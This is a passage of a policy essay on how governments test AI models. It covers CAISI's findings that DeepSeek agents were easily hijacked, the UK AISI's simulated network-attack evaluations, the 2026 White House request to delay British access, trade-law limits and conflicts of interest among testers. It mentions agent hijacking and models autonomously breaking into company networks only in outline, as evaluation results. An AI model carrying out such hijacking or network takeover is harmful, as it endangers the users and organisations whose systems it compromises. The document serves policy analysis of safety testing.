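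American developers can get CAISI's findings privately and act on them. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. CAISI later tested the released product and found two security flaws, which an attacker could have combined with agent hijacking to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. DeepSeek's models did badly against the same general kind of attack, but DeepSeek had no comparable arrangement with CAISI.

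This makes the comparison a weaker measure of what each developer can achieve alone, but it remains almost as useful as advice to buyers, who care about how a product behaves rather than how much help its developer had. A hospital choosing a model in October 2025 had good reason to avoid an agent that was so easy to hijack.

A more technical objection is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's bare weights, whereas people use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through the servers of companies that can add filters and monitoring. DeepSeek could add filters to its app too, so the 94% may overstate the risk to the app's users. For a company that runs the downloaded weights itself, the bare model is the right thing to test. The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model, and reporting it separately is more useful to a buyer than an average over all the American models.

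The cost comparison will also go out of date quickly because developers change their prices. Costs differ for an organisation with its own processors, which pays for electricity and staff rather than for each request.

The Commerce Department, which ran the tests, also promotes American industry, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This interest does not change how a hijacked agent behaved, and other researchers can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests. The private benchmarks are harder to check, though keeping them private prevents developers from training on the questions.

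Unequal publication is a bigger problem. CAISI has published detailed faults of Chinese models, while most of its findings on unreleased American models have gone to the developers and the government. Its predecessor published two joint reports with Britain in late 2024, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press report, stated that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Readers can see DeepSeek's failures in detail but can only guess how often an American model failed a secret test before its developer fixed it. Taiwan's evaluation centre creates a similar imbalance by publishing local companies' scores only with their consent.

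CAISI could correct some of this without revealing anything dangerous by reporting how many American models it had tested before release, how many of those tests found serious faults, and whether the developers fixed the faults in time.

### How Britain tests foreign models

Almost every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests comes from an American-owned company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its models are domestic by the developer's address, but its parent company is American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations. By contrast, South Korea's institute had tested no model before release by August 2026.

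One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model starts by exploring the network and must eventually take full control of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected partners. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

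The step count matters because the rate of complete attacks can rise very suddenly. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, each step is independent of the others, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then the chance for one step multiplied by itself 32 times:

- With 90% success at each step, the model completes about 3% of its attempts.
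- With 96%, it completes about 27%.
- With 99%, it completes about 72%.

A fairly small improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that almost never takes over the network into one that usually does. A tester who counted only complete attacks would get little warning. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so these figures show the effect of a long chain but are not a prediction of any particular model's score.

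The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could therefore conclude that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company once it had a way in, but not that it would succeed against a well-defended bank. The findings can help British agencies decide which systems to repair first and help the developer strengthen its safeguards, but they do not give AISI the power to delay a launch.

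AISI has since needed a harder test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours, without human help. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, but published the Zero Energy result only on 1 December.

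AISI may therefore get early access to a model and still run its most demanding test late. If a test takes five months to build and a developer gives AISI a week, the test has to be ready before the model arrives. AISI wants to run Zero Energy on other companies' models next, but can do so before their release only if it gets access.

### The White House request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the Reuters account carried by CNA, attributes the news to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed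 the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The senior official said the US review should come first so that the government could make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official's other reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

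The first reason is somewhat persuasive. A model that finds software flaws quickly is useful to whoever has it first, and a government would like to repair its own systems before the model spreads. Theft is also a risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). But Irving was describing the companies' security, not AISI's. And if AISI tests a model on the developer's own servers, its access need not create another copy to steal.

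A weakness in the argument is that British testers are not the main route by which a new model reaches attackers, since customers in many countries can use it once it launches. Keeping AISI out before launch protects American systems from the British government for a few weeks, but gives British hospitals and power companies less warning.

It is also unclear how long the policy had existed. Press reports treated the request as a change, whereas the official described an existing rule. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. His statement and the official's can both be true if American officials had finished testing Astra before AISI began.

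Testing second can leave AISI with no time to test a model before its release. If a company finishes a model 40 days before launch and American officials test it for 30, AISI gets ten days. If the company finishes it 30 days before launch, AISI gets none, even though nobody has refused it access. The companies could avoid this by postponing the launch, which would cost them money, or by letting both governments test at once, which the request ruled out.

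Anthropic seems to have complied. It launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The evidence on other models is weaker. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro interpreted the request as covering these models and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but neither company confirmed this. Once the models were on sale, AISI could test them like any other customer, but without the special access that developers give before release.

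The companies could formally have refused. Politico's sources described a request, though several later reports call the measure a ban or an order. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's report, describes their choice as one between keeping models from AISI and displeasing the White House. The block on foreign nationals had come only a few months earlier, so a company had reason to think that an order might follow if it refused.

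### The British response and the reversal

British officials avoided a public quarrel, playing down the effect and stressing that the two countries were working closely together. A government statement said that AISI continued to work with American officials and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could deal with these risks alone. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker that could help write common global standards. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

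On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately replied to Reuters' questions about it. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal, announcing that Britain had worked with the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models.

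British accounts differ slightly on how the UK regained access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, following the Telegraph, credits Narayan's lobbying. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, Narayan credits a summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives could talk. Butcher adds that the restored access included Google DeepMind's models, although the September reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

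Neither account gives the terms. AISI might now test at the same time as American officials, or it might still test second but with a guaranteed period before launch. The first arrangement would be much better for AISI because it would not lose time whenever an American review ran late.

Britain also did not use the occasion to give AISI legal powers over developers. Narayan prepared amendments to a cybersecurity bill, but as Butcher describes them, they would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Narayan also argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology to gain more influence over AI. That would be a slow way to solve the testing problem, because AISI could not learn what the next American model can do by testing a British one.

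On 24 October the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, companies and governments had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The episode supports the British case for early access, since defenders who know which flaws a new model can find have more time to fix them.

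### Changes at CAISI in the autumn

CAISI was in a weaker position than its British counterpart. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The account comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

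In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the post within days of starting. The successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the same report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Britain's additional £120 million is more than ten times that amount, though it may be spread over several years. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked for more money and support for the centre.

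Critics fear that the White House could alter findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the change think that a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. Both could happen. The White House could use a frightening test result to justify restricting a model, or leave the result unpublished to allow a quick launch. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Without those reports, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed a finding.

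The centre's small budget also affects Britain, because if the White House again insists on going first, AISI may have to wait for American testers who have far less money than it does. The NSA could take over some of the work, but its benchmark under the executive order covers cyberattacks, so CAISI or another agency would still have to test for biological and chemical weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued on 17 November that AISI should prove its worth beyond its relationships with the frontier companies.

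## The arguments for testing domestic models first, foreign models first, or all by one rule

Officials usually defend one testing decision at a time, as the White House did when it said that American systems had to be secure before British testers saw a new model. Such decisions rest on more general arguments about whose models a government should test first. The strength of these arguments depends mostly on whether anyone will act on the test results.

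### The case for domestic models

The main argument for testing domestic models first is that a government has more influence over them. A test is most useful when someone can act on the result. A government can insist on changes to a model it builds or funds by withholding money or delaying the launch, but it can rarely insist on changes to a foreign company's model. On this view, it should use its limited testing time on domestic models.

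The conclusion follows only if the government is willing to use its influence, and South Korea's ministry did not use its influence for early safety testing. The difference in influence can also be small. OpenAI says it quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, although CAISI could not have forced it to. A smaller country might wait longer for a developer to respond.

A second argument is that taxpayers hold a government responsible for a model they have paid for, so it owes them a check of that model before it examines anyone else's. Something like this happened in Taiwan, where a research institution withdrew a language model for traditional Chinese in October 2023, apparently because of controversial output. Taiwan's Control Yuan, which investigates failings in government, then looked into official support for such models, including how the state evaluated them. Its first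 criticism was that the TAIDE project had only 58 datasets from public bodies to train on, and that only two of those were complete on the government's open-data platform.

But a government is just as responsible for a foreign model it buys. A Japanese official who passes on wrong advice from Claude does the same damage as one who relies on a domestic model. Responsibility is a reason to test any model the state funds or uses, but not a reason to test a private domestic model such as Kakao's first.

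A more practical argument is that testers have to learn. Tang invited other developers to join TAIDE in AIEC's pilot partly so that both sides could improve the tests. New testing teams make mistakes, and a willing developer will explain odd results and let the team try again, so the team should practise on a cooperative developer's model before it gets a few days with a reluctant company's. This is sensible, but it supports testing domestic models first only while the team is learning, and only if domestic developers are the most willing. Britain's AISI has gained its experience mostly on models from American-owned companies.

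### The case for foreign models

The argument for the opposite order has four premises:

1. In most countries, more people use foreign models than national ones.
2. The foreign models are often more capable, so their misuse can do more harm.
3. Their developers answer mainly to other governments, which have little reason to look for faults that affect only users abroad.
4. A small testing team should go where an undetected fault would do the most harm.

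It follows that the team should test foreign models first.

No government appears to have adopted the argument for testing foreign models first as a general policy, though several people have made parts of it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) warned that dependence on foreign technology exposes Taiwan's economy, culture and society to foreign influence, and objected that ChatGPT's Chinese resembles the language used in China. It concluded that Taiwan should build its own model, but that would not help people already using ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021), a chapter on trade law, argues that governments should regulate foreign AI and that it must be "locally responsible". American officials acted on a similar concern when they told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, but they also test American models, and do so earlier.

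The premise about use is plausible for South Korea, where the government is launching a free chatbot to reduce dependence on foreign services. It is false for China, where ChatGPT has never been officially available. The premise about capability is true of the best American models, but their developers and two governments have often tested those already. Another test of whether GPT-6 Astra can break into a network would add little to AISI's, but testing how it answers medical questions in Korean could add a lot, since results in English may not apply to Korean.

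The argument also assumes that testing a foreign model has some effect. A developer may ignore the findings of a small country's institute. The institute can still warn the public, and ministries can refuse to buy the model, but a warning protects only the people who hear it and stop using the model.

### One testing slot and two models

A small calculation shows how influence and numbers of users pull against each other. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a government has one team, which can test one model before a fixed launch date. A foreign model already has 23 million users in the country, and there is a 10% chance that the team's findings lead to a repair. A new domestic model will have 2 million users from the launch date, and the chance of a repair is 90%. Multiplying users by chance gives the number of people who benefit on average:

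- Foreign model: 23 million × 10% = 2.3 million
- Domestic model: 2 million × 90% = 1.8 million

The team should test the foreign model. If the chance that the foreign developer acts is only 5%, the first figure falls to 1.15 million and the team should test the domestic model instead. The two figures are equal at a chance of about 7.8%. Nobody can estimate a company's willingness to act that precisely, so officials could find a defensible number to support whichever order they favour.

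The calculation also assumes that the team never tests the other model. Suppose the team tests it after launch instead. The foreign model runs on its developer's servers, so a repair is as likely then as before launch. If the domestic model is open-weight, people will already have downloaded it, and the chance of a repair that reaches them might fall from 90% to 30%.

| Situation (invented values) | Domestic first: users who benefit | Foreign first: users who benefit |
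|---|---|---|
| One test only, 10% chance for the foreign model | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |
| One test only, 5% chance for the foreign model | 1.8 million | 1.15 million |
| Second test after the launch, 10% chance | 4.1 million | 2.9 million |
| Launch waits for both tests, 10% chance | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |

In the third row, the domestic model should be tested first, although fewer people use it, because testing it late wastes most of the opportunity. This is a better argument for testing domestic models first than the arguments about ownership, and it applies equally to a foreign open-weight model about to be released.

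If the domestic model's launch can wait, the order of testing no longer affects the total. The government should then test the foreign model first, because 23 million people are exposed to its faults every day, while the domestic model cannot harm the public before its launch. This holds even if the chance that the foreign model will be repaired is 5%. However, 2 million people would get the domestic model some weeks later.

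The number of users is an incomplete measure of a model's risk. A criminal may use a model against people who have never used it, and one serious fault can matter more than a thousand minor ones. A team that suspects a model could help someone make a weapon should test it early, even if it has few users.

### What a deadline may do to the test

A fixed launch date may also make the test itself worse. Nobody appears to have published a study of this for AI models, but there is one for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide on new drugs by set deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that it approved many drugs just before the deadline, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later showed serious safety problems, compared with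 3% of 216 others.

That is roughly 14 drugs against 6, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But it does not prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with unclear evidence, and those drugs would then be more likely both to be decided near the deadline and to have problems later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs from the FDA's faster approval routes also lead to more safety measures later. Some of those drugs reach patients on less evidence, so this finding does not isolate the effect of deadlines either.

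According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on staff and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as quick without the risk that deadlines add. The same remedy would suit AI projects with tight schedules, such as Apertus and South Korea's free chatbot. A tester who gets a strange result three days before a launch may not have time to repeat the test. Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, most bodies that test AI models cannot stop a launch.

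### One rule for every model

People can compare two models' results only if the models took the same test under the same conditions. Officials who set different conditions for each model can also favour a company without anyone noticing. So a government should apply one published rule to every model, wherever it comes from.

Taiwan has partly done this. Tang described AIEC's "independent setup" as a way to evaluate Llama and other models as well as TAIDE. Taiwan News reported that AIEC now scores models on the same three criteria wherever they come from. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also runs a platform where public agencies can try 32 language models, including TAIDE, Gemini and ChatGPT, before they buy. An agency can have each model draft the same letter and see which does best.

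However, a common rule requires more than using the same questions. Even when every model is given the same test, AIEC's consent rule and Japan's plan to offer domestic developers repair data can both bias the comparison. The questions can also bias it if they were written with one country's models in mind.

Applying one rule to all models also doesn't settle which to test first, so a government with a single testing team needs a principle for choosing. Testing in order of application will usually put domestic models first, because foreign developers seldom apply, while testing in order of user numbers will put foreign models first in many countries. Neither principle depends on nationality. The testing-slot calculation suggests a third, which is to start with models whose release nobody can undo and then test the rest in order of likely harm. Officials would still have to judge likely harm,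 so they should publish their method before they know which models are waiting.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have already agreed to a rule about the order of testing, though not with AI in mind. Article 5.2.1 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a government that tests whether products meet its rules to test foreign products as quickly as it can and "in a no less favourable order" than similar domestic ones. If a company has to pass before it can sell, going first is an advantage, so a queue that always put domestic products first would break this article, while one that put foreign products first would not.

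Testing foreign products more strictly is harder to defend. Under Article 2.1, technical rules must treat them no less favourably than similar domestic products. Under Article 5.1.2, tests may be no stricter than necessary to give the government confidence that a product complies, given the risks. National security and human safety are legitimate aims, so a government could require a hijacking test for every model that reads customers' email. It would struggle to justify requiring that test only for foreign models, because domestic ones may have the same weakness.

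Under another article, a testing body may repeat only the tests needed to restore confidence after a product changes. If a developer has trained a model further, that could mean almost all of them. Under a further article, governments should accept each other's test results where they can, provided the methods are equally reliable. A small country could then rely on a foreign body for cyberattack tests and spend its own time on tests in local languages, if the foreign body shared its findings.

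The agreement applies to products, so it may not cover chatbots. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that generative AI cannot generally be classified as "goods" and analyses it as a service. Governments have still used the agreement for AI rules. The European Union notified its AI Act to the responsible WTO committee in November 2021, according to Azevedo (2024) in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. In *From transparency to standards*, Azevedo (2025) values the committee as a place where governments can discuss each other's AI rules in advance. But a government can notify a law as a precaution, so notification does not prove that the agreement applies.

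If a chatbot is a service, the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* applies instead. Article II requires governments to treat similar services from all foreign members alike, apart from exemptions they have listed. A country that required tests of Chinese chatbots but not of American ones would need an exemption or an exception. The duty to treat foreign services no less favorably than domestic ones is narrower, because it binds a country only in the service sectors where it has made commitments, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

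Where the duty applies, identical rules may not satisfy it. Under Article XVII, a rule that is the same for everyone still counts as less favourable to foreign suppliers if it shifts competition towards domestic ones. A footnote adds that governments need not compensate for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign. An examination in Korean might put a foreign developer at such a disadvantage, but it would be hard to call the test unfair if the service is for Korean speakers.

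The services agreement makes exceptions for measures necessary for public order, privacy or safety, unless they are disguised protectionism. WTO members may also take action they consider necessary for their essential security, but only in connection with military supplies, nuclear materials, or war and other international emergencies. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) describes this discretion as broad. A government could perhaps invoke the security exception for a model that helps an enemy during a war, but ordinary worry about foreign vocabulary or values does not look like an emergency.

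Trade law applies to few of the tests that governments now run. Both agreements exclude what a government buys for its own use, so neither stops Japan from inviting only domestic developers to supply its civil service, although a separate WTO agreement on government purchasing may. AIEC and CAISI do not require a model to pass a test before its developer can sell it. China's filing is the clearest case of a compulsory test, and it applies to both domestic and foreign services. A developer that thinks a test is unfair cannot complain to the WTO directly and has to persuade its government to do so.

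### India's two weeks of permission

A rule that treats models from every country alike can still favour large companies over new ones. A WTO report summarised in eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade* warns that differences between countries' AI rules may burden small businesses in particular. India's government faced this objection in March 2024, when it asked for control over releases and then dropped most of that demand within two weeks.

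On 1 March, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to seek the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) describes the advisory as covering all intermediaries and platforms. On that wording, it made no distinction between Indian and foreign companies, or between a start-up and Google.

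Critics feared that India's advisory would stifle start-ups, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* reports that the lack of agreed definitions for terms such as "untested" made matters worse. Every new model is under-tested in some sense, and the advisory might have required permission from a careful company that reported its doubts but not from a careless one that called its model reliable. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. He had an interest in the outcome, since Perplexity might have needed permission.

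The main burden on a new developer is delay. In a hypothetical case where permission takes three months, a start-up with enough money for nine months would spend a third of that time waiting, and might have no income until the decision. A large company could rely on income from its other products. China's filing process also takes time, but a Chinese company knows the pass marks in advance and can prepare for them.

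On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission or, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, a status report to the government. Platforms should instead label under-tested models to warn users, according to Elets eGov's *IT Ministry Revises AI Advisory, Govt Permission No Longer Required* (2024). This is much cheaper for a start-up, but it leaves users to deal with the risk, because someone warned that a chatbot is unreliable still cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

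Nachiappan sees the quick withdrawal as a sign that the government is nimble. India offers little evidence about the effects of compulsory permission, because the rule did not last long enough to harm many start-ups or protect many users, but it does show how quickly an industry can turn against a vague rule. A rule that applied only above a certain number of users, with published tests and a deadline for the government's answer, would burden new developers less. A user threshold could not cover open-weight models in the same way, since a small company can release one that spreads beyond its control.

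### When one government funds, promotes and tests a model

Every order of testing works badly if the testers want a particular result. A bad score will embarrass a ministry that has funded a national model and praised it in public. AIEC is also meant to promote Taiwan's AI industry, and Euroview, the magazine of the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan, reported that officials aimed for domestic products to pass the centre's evaluations by 2026. Such a target gives officials a reason to coach the companies or make the test easier. It does not prove that they did either, and AIEC did publish TAIDE's weak examination scores.

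The most obvious remedy is to separate the developer from the tester, as Taiwan did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants went further and thought that no organisation should provide services to developers and later audit them. By that standard, AIEC should not advise a company on improving its model and then publish the model's score.

Separate offices are not enough if one is much weaker than the other. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes a drug agency that gave more than three times as much money and staff to approving medicines as to monitoring their safety. In its example of the painkiller rofecoxib, the FDA wanted a warning about heart risks on the label, but the industry objected, negotiations took over a year, and the information ended up in a less prominent place. An AI safety institute could lose the same kind of argument if it sits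 inside a ministry that is rushing to launch a national model.

Outside testers have no national model to defend, but they can have other conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and recommends public registers of such ties and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. These measures work best for financial conflicts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain. Those conflicts are more likely than financial ones when a government tests its own country's model against a rival's.

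*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that national interests also make government funding a problem for a body that monitors both domestic and foreign systems. It recommends funding from charitable foundations instead, but notes that the foundations interested in AI safety have strong assumptions and are mostly American. It also suggests that governments contribute jointly through international bodies. Two countries could test each other's national models more cheaply. South Korea and Singapore already run joint studies, and Singapore's testers would have little reason to protect a Korean ministry from embarrassment.

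A tester also needs to keep its access after reporting bad results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers can withdraw AISI's access at any time. An institute in that position may hesitate to publish a harsh report. Taiwan planned to have AIEC set the test items and private laboratories run the tests, as Tang told the foreign companies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript. Several laboratories could check each other's results, but if developers choose and pay them, the most lenient one may get the most business.

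Published methods let outsiders catch some of this. A testing body can publish its criteria, sample questions, scoring rules and the number of attempts each developer had, while keeping the live questions secret. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that testers also be free to report that they did not have enough evidence, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. This rule would be especially useful for foreign models, whose developers often give testers only limited access.

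Someone must also have the power to postpone the launch. In May 2026, while the White House was still considering its order on early access, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. She wanted independent institutes at universities and nonprofits to test models and publish the results. Their reports would put pressure on a developer but could not stop a release.

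For a national model, the government can create that power in the funding agreement. The agreement could name the results that would delay the launch before anyone runs the test, and give the decision to a body outside the ministry that funds the model. Ministers might still want the right to overrule that body, for instance if a delay would leave hospitals without a service they need. If they overrule it, they should have to publish the test result and their reasons before the launch.
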